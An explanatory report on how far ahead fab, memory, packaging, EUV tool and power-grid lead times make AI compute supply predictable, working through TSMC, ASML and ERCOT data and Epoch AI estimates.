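# How far ahead fab, packaging and power commitments make AI compute supply predictable

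## AI compute supply, lead times and the argument for predictability

AI compute supply is the computing power of the AI chips that the industry can produce and switch on in a given period. Since about 2023, buyers have wanted more than the industry could make. Computing power is one of the main inputs to training and running AI models, so people who forecast AI progress also try to forecast supply. A new chip factory, memory line, packaging line or power connection takes from under a year to about five years to bring into use, so companies have already made many of the decisions that will determine supply over the next few years. It is still unclear how far ahead this makes supply predictable, and how much it helps people forecast when AI will reach particular capabilities.

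### One chip, from wafer to running server

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the huge volume of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Google (whose chips go by the name TPU), Amazon (Trainium), AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. These five companies had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, with Nvidia responsible for about half the units and over 66% of the computing power. (Epoch AI is a research group that keeps public databases on AI hardware, and much of the public data on this subject comes from it.)

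Design alone takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS. The finished design goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Machines lay down a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this for each layer, over hundreds of steps. The finest layers need an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tool, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The finished wafer carries many copies of the same processor, which a plant cuts apart and tests. Each good piece is a logic die, the part of the chip that computes.

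A logic die is of little use unless data reaches it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory dies stacked and wired together vertically, supplies that data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, because conventional packaging cannot fit the connections densely enough.

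After packaging, the chips go onto boards, the boards into servers alongside ordinary processors and networking gear, and the servers into racks. One of Nvidia's recent systems holds 72 AI chips. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble and test its products. The racks go into a data centre, which needs cooling equipment, usually backup generators, and electricity from the grid or from on-site (behind-the-meter) generation.

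A single chip goes from fabrication to use fairly quickly. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC fabricates the logic die roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it roughly 8 weeks before (another of its datasets uses 12 weeks for the die). Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database adds about a quarter between sale and deployment. On these assumptions, a die fabricated in January is in use around August.

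AI compute supply depends on every input. A chip can't ship without HBM, and a finished chip sits unused without electricity. At any given time, one input is therefore the binding constraint, and adding more of the others doesn't increase total output.

### Counting compute

Chips differ so much in performance that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates its version by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's (about 2 × 10¹⁵) and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Real performance can differ from these specifications. The choice of measure can also greatly affect estimates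 of growth. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times.

The stock is all the AI compute installed at a given date, and the flow is what is added in a quarter or a year. By Epoch AI's count, chip designers had delivered roughly 15 million H100e by late 2025. That figure is close to the stock, though some delivered chips were still waiting to be installed. Epoch AI also finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If growth holds steady at the current rate, the stock will also multiply by 2.5 each year, and three fifths of the world's AI compute will always be less than a year old.

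Data centres are also measured in power. Critical IT power is the electricity that the servers draw, excluding cooling and conversion losses. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, held 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts (MW) of IT power in September 2026, and projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. The stock is therefore 199,000 H100e, and the net flow over the two years would be 705,000. Using Epoch AI's default ratios, the AI chips account for about 136 of the 237 MW and other server parts and networking use the rest, while the whole facility needs up to about 284 MW at peak. The projected compute rises about 4.5-fold on 1.7 times the power, from about 840 H100e per megawatt to about 2,290. Predicting the site's compute therefore requires knowing which chips Google will install as well as how much power the site will have.

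### What a lead time can and cannot support

Lead time here means the time from a firm decision to add capacity until that capacity produces usable output. It differs from the roughly seven months a chip spends passing through existing lines, and from the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods. Nvidia means the latter when it reports lead times of more than 12 months from its suppliers.

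Suppose a packaging plant handles 100 lots a month. Its owner is building capacity for another 40 lots a month, which should open in nine months, and any further expansion would take 18 months. How many lots a month will the plant handle a year from now?

The supply ceiling is 140, because nothing the owner decides today can add a line in time. The lead time alone establishes this ceiling, assuming the existing machines cannot run any faster, but it doesn't establish a floor. The new building may open late, a fault may stop some of the machines, or customers may disappear and leave the plant half idle. To say that output will be at least 90, you need evidence about how firm the orders are and how often such projects fail. To estimate an expected level, say 125, you also need to judge typical delays and typical use of the plant. It is easy to mistake "no more than 140" for "about 140", and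 much confident talk about compute supply depends on that mistake.

### The predictability horizon

The predictability horizon is how far ahead someone can forecast supply within a stated margin at a stated confidence. Suppose a forecaster at date *t* gives a central estimate *M* for supply at *t* + *h*, with an 80% interval, a range that should contain the true figure four times out of five. The horizon is the largest *h* for which the interval lies between *M*/1.25 and 1.25*M*, for that *h* and every smaller one. If the central estimate is 100, the interval has to fit between 80 and 125.

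Both the 80% and the 1.25 are choices, and the horizon depends heavily on them. A hypothetical forecaster might know today's flow perfectly but have an 80% interval for its annual growth rate that runs from 1.2 times too low to 1.2 times too high, with the error compounding each year. That forecaster's horizon is 1.2 years if the allowed error is a factor of 1.25, 2.2 years if it is 1.5, and 3.8 years if it is 2. One way to judge whether 1.25 is strict is to convert it into time: when supply grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, an error of 1.25 times in the amount is equivalent to an error of about three months in the date.

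How far ahead supply is predictable also depends on whether the forecast is of the total stock of chips or the flow of new ones. *Compute Forecast* (Romeo Dean, April 2025) projected a world stock of 40 million H100e at the end of 2026 and a flow of 60 million during 2027, for a total of 100 million. Suppose the 2026 figure is right but the 2027 flow is 84 million. The flow forecast would be off by a factor of 1.4, well outside the margin, while the total stock would be 124 million, which is just within it. Existing chips dilute the error in the forecast of new ones, so stock is predictable further ahead than flow. But the advantage is smaller than in a slow-growing industry, where most of next year's stock already exists.

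Current supply isn't known exactly either. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for past chip sales extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the matching 80% intervals extend a factor of about 1.37. A typical single estimate of this sort therefore fails the 1.25 standard even before any forecasting, so its horizon is zero. The world total should do better, because errors in individual estimates partly cancel and Epoch AI is more confident about Nvidia, the largest supplier, than about the others. Still, a standard much tighter than 1.25 would require forecasts to be more precise than anyone outside the companies can be about past sales.

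### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in place, the case for predictability goes as follows.

1. Capacity that nobody has started to build cannot produce anything within its lead time.
2. Outsiders can observe existing commitments, and companies mostly carry them out.
3. Outsiders can identify the binding constraint, and buyers can gain little by working around it.
4. Capacity converts into compute at a known rate.

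Therefore supply is predictable for about the lead time of the binding constraint. A final premise connects this to AI itself:

5. Knowing supply that far ahead improves forecasts of when AI will reach given capabilities.

The premise about unbuilt capacity sets a ceiling on supply, for the reason the packaging plant illustrates. The premise about commitments is meant to set a floor and raise the expected level towards the ceiling. A commitment here means an order, deposit, contract or construction start that is costly to reverse. Nvidia says in its annual report that it has paid deposits and premiums to secure future supply, prepaid for manufacturing capacity and placed orders it cannot cancel. It also warns that governments' and companies' announced plans to buy its chips are often non-binding, and non-binding plans do not count as commitments here. Nvidia's 2026 statement that it had "visibility"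 of at least $1 trillion of demand through 2027 is harder to classify, because the word could cover both signed orders and expectations. Construction is easier to check from outside. Epoch AI finds data centres in satellite images and permits, but it lists a planned site only once work has begun, so most of its coverage extends only two or three years ahead.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. A chip designer short of logic could therefore outbid a phone maker for wafers, while one short of packaging or HBM had almost no other buyers to outbid and had to wait for new production lines. The main bottleneck has also shifted over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) places it in packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 and in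 memory after that, with the memory shortage expected to last through 2027 and advanced logic expected to become a more serious limit over the next few years. Each shift changes which component's lead time matters most for predicting AI compute supply.

The conversion premise covers the factors used to convert wafers into H100e: the number of good dies per wafer, the number of dies and amount of HBM per chip, and the chip's speed. For data centres, the rate is H100e per megawatt, which nearly triples in the Omaha projection. A changing rate still counts as known if the forecaster can foresee the change, for instance from chip designs that companies have announced.

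Dean's forecast, a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, applies this argument one input at a time. He judged that wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production over the following three years. He expected packaging and HBM to limit its growth to about 1.65 times a year, and better chips to contribute another 1.35 times. Multiplied, these give growth of about 2.25 times a year, enough to take the stock from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027.

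To get from there to AI capabilities, Dean also had to estimate what share of the world's compute the leading AI company would control (15–20% by the end of 2027) and how it would divide that share between training runs, experiments, synthetic data and serving customers. He described the production estimates as "uncertain but informed" and the later parts as far more dependent on the scenario. The share matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used just 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Two forecasters could agree on chip production and power capacity and still differ severalfold in their estimates of the compute used for the largest training run.

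## Lead times for chip fabs, memory and advanced packaging

Unbuilt capacity cannot produce anything until its lead time has passed. The lead time for a chip plant is hard to estimate because it depends on how much of the plant already exists when the company decides to expand.

Leading-edge logic has the longest lead time of the chip inputs. TSMC chief executive C. C. Wei said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, that a new fab (a chip factory) takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, he gave a figure of five to seven years, which includes developing a new manufacturing process, such as the A14 process that TSMC plans to bring into volume production in 2028. A company that starts work today on a process beyond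 the current roadmap is therefore unlikely to sell wafers from it before the end of 2031. The April figure is the relevant one for supply over the next few years, because AI chips will come from processes that already work or nearly do, namely N3, its successor N2, and then A14.

### From land to finished wafers

A fab needs land with power and water, and permission to build on it. According to 蔡 (2026), in *台積電宣布台南再建3奈米廠*, TSMC's construction team visited the mayor of Tainan, in southern Taiwan, at the end of 2025, signed for a plot in June 2026 and then broke ground on an N2 fab. It took only six months to get from the visit to the signing because the city had already planned the district for industry and obtained the interior ministry's approval, which are the slow steps. By the time of the visit, the city could hand over the land within three months.

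Builders then put up the shell and the cleanroom, which they must finish before anyone can bring in chipmaking tools. TSMC doesn't say how long this step takes. If installation and qualification take 9 to 17 months, as the company's second Arizona fab suggests, a two-to-three-year project leaves about 7 to 27 months for the building. The low end of that range looks too short. When SK Hynix decided in April 2024 to build M15X, a memory plant beside an existing one in Cheongju, South Korea, it allowed 19 months to complete the building.

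The company can order tools before construction starts, and for EUV tools it should. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on many planes, then reassembles and retests it, which takes many months. The queue is now the bigger problem. ASML said in October that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*), and customers were trying to place orders as far ahead as 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). A buyer with reserved delivery slots can have its tools when the cleanroom opens, but a newcomer might wait until 2029 unless ASML expands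 again or another customer gives up a slot.

Even TSMC, presumably the best-placed equipment buyer, has changed its tone. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans. In October he acknowledged that equipment supply was tight, but said TSMC had prepared with its suppliers well in advance.

Qualification follows installation. Engineers run test wafers and adjust the tools until the new line makes dies as good as those from an established one, and customers check the results for their own designs. At the second Arizona fab, TSMC was moving in and installing tools in mid-October 2026, 9 to 11 months before production is due to start in the third quarter of 2027. In its prepared remarks in April, TSMC had mentioned finished construction there but no tools. If installation began between April and mid-October, installation and qualification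 together take 9 to 17 months. TSMC had already reported the building complete in the first half of 2025, so it probably stood without tools for a year or more, and the time from finished construction to production probably overstates how long installation and qualification take.

The last step is the ramp, in which the fab adds tools and raises its yield, the share of dies that work. Forecasters tend to underrate this step. Suppose an N3 fab is designed for 25,000 wafers a month, or 300,000 a year. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data centre filled with Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, uses about 55,000 N3 wafers, so a full year's output would supply about 5.5 gigawatts if AI took all of it. If output rises linearly to full capacity over one year, the fab makes 150,000 wafers in its first year. If the rise takes two years, it makes 75,000 in the first. Both ramps lie within Wei's range, so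 a forecaster who knows the exact opening date can still be wrong about first-year output by a factor of two.

| Step | Duration, as of late 2026 | What can run alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | About 6 months on prepared land in Tainan; can be years elsewhere | Tool orders |
| Shell and cleanroom | Roughly 7–27 months, probably in the upper half | Tool manufacture |
| Tool order and delivery | Fits within construction for buyers with reserved slots; new EUV orders may wait until 2029 | Site work and construction |
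| Installation and qualification | About 9–17 months | Construction of the fab's later phases |
| Ramp to full volume | 12–24 months | Installation of further tools |

The durations for construction and for installation come from so few cases that they are only good to within several months.

### Three starting points

A company with a finished, empty cleanroom and tools on the way starts at the fourth row and can expect its first volume output in 9 to 17 months, so it is worth building cleanroom space early. An analyst on the April call suggested that a shortage of cleanroom space was slowing TSMC down, and Wei replied that the company was working with builders and equipment suppliers to speed up its schedule.

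If the company owns a suitable site but has no spare building, a new fab takes the two to three years Wei gave. Building on new land adds about six months, based on the Tainan case, for a total of 30 to 42 months. Building far from home takes longer. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began commercial production there in the fourth quarter of 2024, 53 to 55 months later.

Existing fabs can also increase output without new construction. TSMC is converting N5 tools to N3, moving production between processes and getting more wafers from every site. It has not quantified these measures, but they make fab lead times a less reliable guide to supply, because N3 output can rise sooner than a new N3 fab could be built.

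### TSMC's building programme in October 2026

Wei said TSMC is building at an unprecedented pace. *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese-language account of the company's October call, lists nearly 25 projects in its summary but nearly 20 fabs in its transcript. The lower figure fits better with Wei's own breakdown of 13 logic and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad. The higher figure may include projects that are not whole fabs.

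Four of the fabs will make N3 wafers, and TSMC has given a production date for each.

| N3 fab | First announced | Volume production due | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, second fab | December 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 | 55–58 |
| Japan, second fab | February 2024 | 2028 | 47–59 |
| Tainan, new fab | April 2026 | First half of 2027 | 9–14 |
| Tainan, extra fab | October 2026 | First half of 2028 | 15–20 |

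All of these intervals fall outside the two to three years that Wei says it takes to build a fab. The overseas fabs are slower because TSMC changed its plans for them. It first planned to open the second Arizona fab in 2026, then postponed it to 2028. In January 2026, Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC had moved the opening up to the second half of 2027 after American customers pressed for more chips, and by October the company was aiming for the third quarter. TSMC chose N3 for the fab in Japan only after announcing the project.

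Nine months is too short to build an N3 fab, so the Tainan fab that TSMC announced in April must have been well under way by then. The extra Tainan fab also seems to have been planned before it was announced. If installation and qualification take at least 9 of its 15 to 20 months, at most 11 are left for construction, well short of the 19 that SK Hynix allowed for M15X. TSMC was already planning 13 fabs in Taiwan in July, and the number was still 13 when it announced the extra fab in October. TSMC most likely assigned to N3 a building that was already in its plans. One project may instead have dropped off the list as another joined it, but the short schedule makes that less likely.

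Kaohsiung, another southern city, has a similar history. TSMC announced a fab there in November 2021 for older processes, switched the plan to N2 in August 2023, and started N2 production in late 2025. 三立新聞網 reports in *加碼對美投資！台積電擴建2奈米 產業人士曝「護國神山」5年計畫* that the fab took only two years from announcement to mass production, but that counts from the switch to N2.

A company's announcement is poor evidence of when it made its decision. Supply can arrive sooner after an announcement than the lead time seems to permit, because the company quietly started earlier or repurposed a building. A company can also announce a fab years before it commits to a date. When TSMC announced at least four more Arizona fabs in July, analysts asked twice for a schedule. Wei said there was a plan but not a firm one, because the timing would depend on the market and customers.

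### High-bandwidth memory

HBM begins as ordinary DRAM wafers. The fabs that make them go through the same steps as logic fabs and also use EUV tools, though for fewer layers. The memory maker then thins the dies, stacks them on a base die and tests the stack. TSMC makes some base dies on N3, so a shortage of N3 wafers can also affect memory supply. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin needs about 170,000 DRAM wafers, or three for every N3 wafer.

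Memory makers have published less than TSMC about how long each step takes. Based on the M15X plant, a building on an existing site takes 19 months. If installation and qualification take another 6 to 12 months (an assumption, set somewhat below the logic figure because DRAM is the simpler process), the total is about two to two and a half years. If the cleanroom is already finished, only those 6 to 12 months remain. A memory maker can increase HBM output faster still by switching over DRAM lines that serve phones and PCs, which leaves less memory for those devices.

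The first step can take many years at a new site. SK Hynix announced a cluster of memory fabs at Yongin, south of Seoul, in 2019. Disputes over water and permits delayed the project, and the company didn't break ground on the first fab until February 2025. At that point it planned to finish the building in May 2027. On that schedule, the project would take eight years from announcement to finished building, including a little over two years of construction.

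The chip designer also has to approve HBM before using it, and building faster does not shorten this step. Samsung announced a 12-layer HBM3E stack in February 2024, and press reports put Nvidia's approval in September 2025. Samsung had the plant and tools throughout those 19 months, but that capacity did not add to Nvidia's supply.

### Advanced packaging

CoWoS is quicker to expand. It uses coarser patterns than the logic chips it joins and needs no EUV tools, and its equipment had lead times of six to nine months in 2026. If floor space is available and installation and qualification take three months (again an assumption), a packaging line takes 9 to 12 months from order to output.

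Adding packaging capacity takes longer when there is no floor space for the equipment. When Taiwan's government announced TSMC's first two packaging plants at Chiayi, in the south of the island, in March 2024, the plan was to finish the first building in 2026 and start volume production in 2028. TSMC can beat a schedule like that, but four years is much longer than nine months, and people who describe packaging as the fast part of the chain usually mean the equipment. In July 2026 the head of Taiwan's science council said that TSMC would build three more plants there, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026).

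That month Wei also said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed competition from EMIB, Intel's rival packaging method, because customers who package elsewhere can buy more of TSMC's wafers. A new packaging technology can take as long to develop as a building takes to construct. TSMC had a pilot line in 2026 for CoPoS, its planned method for larger chips, and expected production to start a couple of years later.

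### What a decision in December 2026 can still change

The lead time for usable AI compute is these durations plus the roughly seven months between a die's fabrication and its use, or five months for packaging. The table treats HBM like logic.

| Decision in December 2026 | First volume output | Resulting chips in use |
|---|---|---|
| Put CoWoS tools in existing space | September–December 2027 | February–May 2028 |
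| Put HBM tools in a finished cleanroom | June–December 2027 | January–July 2028 |
| Put logic tools in a finished cleanroom | September 2027–May 2028 | April–December 2028 |
| Add an HBM building to an existing site | January–July 2029 | August 2029–February 2030 |
| Add a logic building to an existing site | December 2028–December 2029 | July 2029–July 2030 |
| Open a new logic site | June 2029–July 2031 | January 2030–February 2032 |

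An expansion of logic, memory or packaging capacity decided now will not add to the compute that data centres switch on in 2027. It can add some in 2028 if the cleanroom exists and the tools arrive. ASML is already short of capacity for 2027 and 2028, so filling a logic cleanroom now mostly means taking EUV tools that would have gone to another fab. New buildings start to add compute in the second half of 2029, but they contribute little before 2030 because production takes time to ramp up.

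For leading-edge logic, then, the premise holds for about two and a half years where new capacity needs a new building, and for little more than one year where a cleanroom is already available. The dates are the earliest at which a decision can have an effect. They do not show how much the plants already under construction will produce, and a forecast of 2028 supply made today depends on fabs like the extra one in Tainan opening in the half-year TSMC has named.

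### The EUV ceiling for 2030

If companies decide soon, they have time to build almost anything by 2030, including whole fabs. But the supply of EUV tools may still limit them, because leading-edge logic fabs and the plants that make DRAM for HBM all need these tools, and ASML, which makes them, expands production slowly. Patel used this limit to estimate the most AI compute the chip industry could produce in 2030.

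He started with the wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin chips: 55,000 on N3, 6,000 on N5 and 170,000 of DRAM. Each N3 wafer passes through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and Patel put the total for all the wafers at about 2 million. That implies four or five passes for each DRAM wafer. A tool that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 591,000 passes a year,

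so a gigawatt a year takes 2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 tools. Patel rounded this up to 3.5.

He then estimated the number of tools. Chipmakers had 250 to 300, and he expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 in 2030. Assuming 87 in 2028 and 93 in 2029, the total at the end of 2030 would be 680 to 730, or roughly 700. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts a year, or 207 with the unrounded divisor. The arithmetic is correct, so the estimate's accuracy depends on its assumptions.

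The most important assumption is that every tool is used for AI. Patel said this won't happen, since phones and PCs will keep some share. If AI gets half the passes, the ceiling is about 104 gigawatts. If it gets only 12%, its 2025 share of advanced logic dies, the ceiling is 25 gigawatts. Neither share is a physical limit, because chipmakers can move wafers from phones to AI, but the range shows how much the 200-gigawatt figure depends on how they choose to divide capacity.

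He also assumed that every tool counted at the end of 2030 had worked all year. ASML will deliver that year's machines throughout the year, and each needs months of reassembly and testing. If a tool takes six months to start work, the average number running during 2030 is about 606, and the ceiling falls to 179 gigawatts. Chips take another seven months to enter service, so the compute that data centres switch on in 2030 comes largely from wafers made between mid-2029 and mid-2030, which lowers the ceiling to about 165 gigawatts.

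Constant throughput is a simplification, as Patel acknowledged. ASML's newer tools are faster, and the company is raising the power of their light source. At an average of 100 wafers an hour instead of 75, the same 700 tools would support 276 gigawatts. But chips made on later processes may need more EUV passes, and designers keep adding memory. Both would lower that figure, and nobody can say yet whether they will outweigh the gains from faster tools.

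ASML's output plans have already changed. Patel thought that even a very aggressive expansion would get it to only a little over 100 EUV tools a year by the end of the decade, because of its supply chain. The light source comes from San Diego, another major module from Connecticut, and the mirrors from Carl Zeiss in Germany, whose specialised staff nobody can quickly replace or add to. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that by October ASML planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, and was studying a further increase because even that would leave customers short. These percentages are for capacity, not numbers of EUV tools, but if both increases applied to EUV output of 60 to 70 tools in 2026 (Patel used both numbers), ASML would make between 101 and 118 in 2028, reaching Patel's end-of-decade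 level two years early.

| Change to Patel's estimate | Ceiling for 2030, in gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| None, recomputed without rounding | 207 |
| AI gets half of all EUV passes | 104 |
| New tools take six months to start work | 179 |
| Tools average 100 wafers an hour | 276 |
| ASML adds 30% in 2027 and 2028, then stays level | 212–234 |
| ASML adds 30% every year to 2030, starting from 70 | 268 |
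| ASML adds 30% in 2027 and 2028, and new tools take six months | 182–199 |

Increasing ASML's output this much barely raises the ceiling. A machine stays in use for a decade or longer, so most of the tools that will be running in 2030 are already in fabs or in ASML's plans for the next two years. The ceiling is therefore predictable unusually far ahead. Patel's forecast of ASML's growth went out of date within seven months, but correcting for that and for start-up time hardly changes his answer.

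Chipmakers could avoid the need for EUV by returning to 7-nanometre chips. When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, raised this option, Dylan Patel thought it possible if buyers became desperate enough, but unlikely on a large scale, because each older chip does less and spreading a model over more of them wastes time and power.

The EUV ceiling is predictable, but it would have been far too high as a forecast of supply for 2026. The same arithmetic, with the 250 to 300 tools that chipmakers had in March, gives a ceiling of 74 to 89 gigawatts for that year. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026. Other countries add to that, but they seem unlikely to close the gap.

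A forecast meets the 1.25 standard for the predictability horizon only if the top of its interval is at most 1.56 times the bottom. With a ceiling of 200 gigawatts, a forecaster would therefore need separate grounds for believing that supply in 2030 will exceed 128 gigawatts. Without them, supply could be 50, 100 or 190 gigawatts, and the forecast fails the standard even if the tool count is accurate. The unit adds more uncertainty. If Patel's gigawatts are IT power, 200 of them could mean anything from 168 million to 458 million H100-equivalents a year, based on the present and projected ratios for Google's Omaha site.

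Constraints closer to the finished chip set lower limits on supply, but those limits last for less time. Dwarkesh Patel guessed that the industry makes 150,000 N3 wafers a month. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would support 33 gigawatts a year, less than half of what the EUV tools would allow. But this limit lasts only until the next fab opens, when N3 capacity can grow.

The EUV ceiling is most useful for ruling out plans that are too large. Elon Musk wants to put 100 gigawatts a year into space by 2028 or 2029, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants 52 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as Altman does, which brings the total to about 256 gigawatts a year. If ASML keeps to its October plans and its tools run at today's speeds, the industry could not make enough chips for all four in 2030, even if it stopped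 making chips for phones.

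## Whether power and data centres set a limit years ahead

Data centres and their electricity supply have their own lead times. Dylan Patel expected American data centres to add 20 gigawatts of critical IT power in 2026. He says the power supply has to be 20–30% larger, so they need 24 to 26 gigawatts, which is more than a quarter of the highest demand recorded on Texas's main grid.

Some people think grid connections and gas turbines will limit AI growth for years, whatever the chipmakers do. Elon Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that lead times for the turbine blades he was looking at ran beyond 2030, and he wants data centres in space partly because power is hard to get on Earth. Dylan Patel thinks companies will get round the shortage with engines, fuel cells, small turbines and batteries. These cost more than grid power, but the extra cost is small compared with the cost of the chips.

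### How a data centre gets a grid connection

In the United States, the developer of a large site applies for a grid connection from the local utility, which works with the regional grid operator. Engineers model how the new demand would affect nearby lines and substations, and list the upgrades needed. The developer commits money, the utility builds the upgrades, and the operator then approves energisation, which allows the site to start drawing power.

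ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, used to study these requests one at a time. Each large new project could invalidate the studies of projects further along, which then had to go through the process again (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT now studies sites of 75 megawatts and above together. The timetable for the first group, called Batch Zero, shows how long the paperwork takes.

| Step | Date for Batch Zero |
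|---|---|
| Developers submit technical studies | 10 July 2026 |
| ERCOT decides which projects qualify | Originally 7 August 2026, now after a state audit due in December |
| ERCOT tells each project how much power it can have | By 9 April 2027 |
| Developers post financial security and prove control of the site | June 2027 |
| ERCOT publishes the plan for network upgrades | Autumn 2027 |
| Sites draw power, up to a yearly allocation | 2028 to 2032 |

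The upgrade plan comes about 15 months after the deadline for studies. A developer who missed Batch Zero can apply for the next batch from summer 2027. If that batch takes as long, its plan will appear in autumn 2028. A company that decides in December 2026 to build a new grid-supplied site in Texas therefore probably won't have full power before 2029. By then, a memory or logic building started today could be close to supplying chips.

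Some sites can connect sooner. ERCOT lets developers who build their own generation count it against the transmission capacity they need. It also offers earlier grid access to those who let it cut their power when local lines are under strain.

The upgrades can take much longer than the studies. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* found that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. In another report that year, the agency put the wait for a large power transformer at up to four years. Transformers lower the transmission network's voltage to levels a site can use, and switchgear (breakers and switches) isolates faults. A site that generates its own power can avoid waiting for a new line, but it still has to buy this kind of equipment.

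### Two kinds of queue

News reports about enormous interconnection queues often don't make clear whether the projects waiting are generators or large loads. Generator queues consist of planned power stations and batteries that would supply electricity to the grid, while large-load queues consist of data centres and factories that would draw electricity from it. The two go through separate processes, although *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recommends borrowing reforms from the generator process to speed up the large-load one. A data centre joins the generator queue only if it will export power, but a slow generator queue still causes it problems because the grid needs enough generation to supply it.

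Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's July 2026 report counted 2,061 gigawatts of active requests from generators to connect to the grid. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, a trade body, the typical project in 2025 took well over three years from request to connection agreement and more than five from request to operation. Of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and developers had withdrawn 75%. Even among those that had signed a connection agreement, more than 40% withdrew.

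The total can also shrink without any new construction. S&P Global (2026) counted 1,740 gigawatts in June 2026, though its coverage may differ from the laboratory's. California's queue fell from 363 gigawatts in 2023 to 182 in 2026, which S&P Global links to stricter rules, deposits and penalties that made developers show their projects were serious.

Large-load queues, by contrast, have grown. ERCOT's rose from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 gigawatts in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and had passed 438 gigawatts by mid-2026. By comparison, the Texas grid's record peak demand is 85.5 gigawatts, and the state added about 23 gigawatts of generation over 2024 and 2025.

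Most of these requests are at a very early stage. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down the 445.8 gigawatts that ERCOT reported in April. Developers had submitted no studies for 321 gigawatts. ERCOT was reviewing 93.7 gigawatts, and another 22 had met its planning requirements. It had approved 3.2 gigawatts that were not yet running. Sites already drawing power accounted for 5.9 gigawatts, or 1.3% of the total. A developer can also file requests for several sites and build on only one, which is presumably why the utility AEP Texas now requires customers to disclose overlapping requests.

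Batch Zero gives a better idea of what might get built. In *ERCOT Update*, ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas (2026), told Texas legislators that projects totalling about 205 gigawatts had enough existing studies to take part. About 65 gigawatts of these should count as "base load", meaning that earlier studies have in effect already secured their capacity. AEP Texas has contracts for 41 gigawatts of new load by 2030, but warns that the timing depends on available resources.

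These smaller numbers are still far too large to use as forecasts, since the 205 gigawatts alone would more than triple the state's record peak. Multiplying them by the 13% completion rate for power stations wouldn't help much, because that rate comes from different projects under older and looser rules. ERCOT considered discounting its load forecast by the share of past computing projects that had connected, but chose to rely on the loads that qualify for Batch Zero. In a preliminary forecast in April, ERCOT had forecast peak demand of 368 gigawatts in 2032, more than four times the record, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close*.

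### Gas turbines

Companies that want a new gas plant usually choose a combined-cycle one, the cheapest and most efficient kind, which uses the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a second, steam turbine. Only GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make the large turbines.

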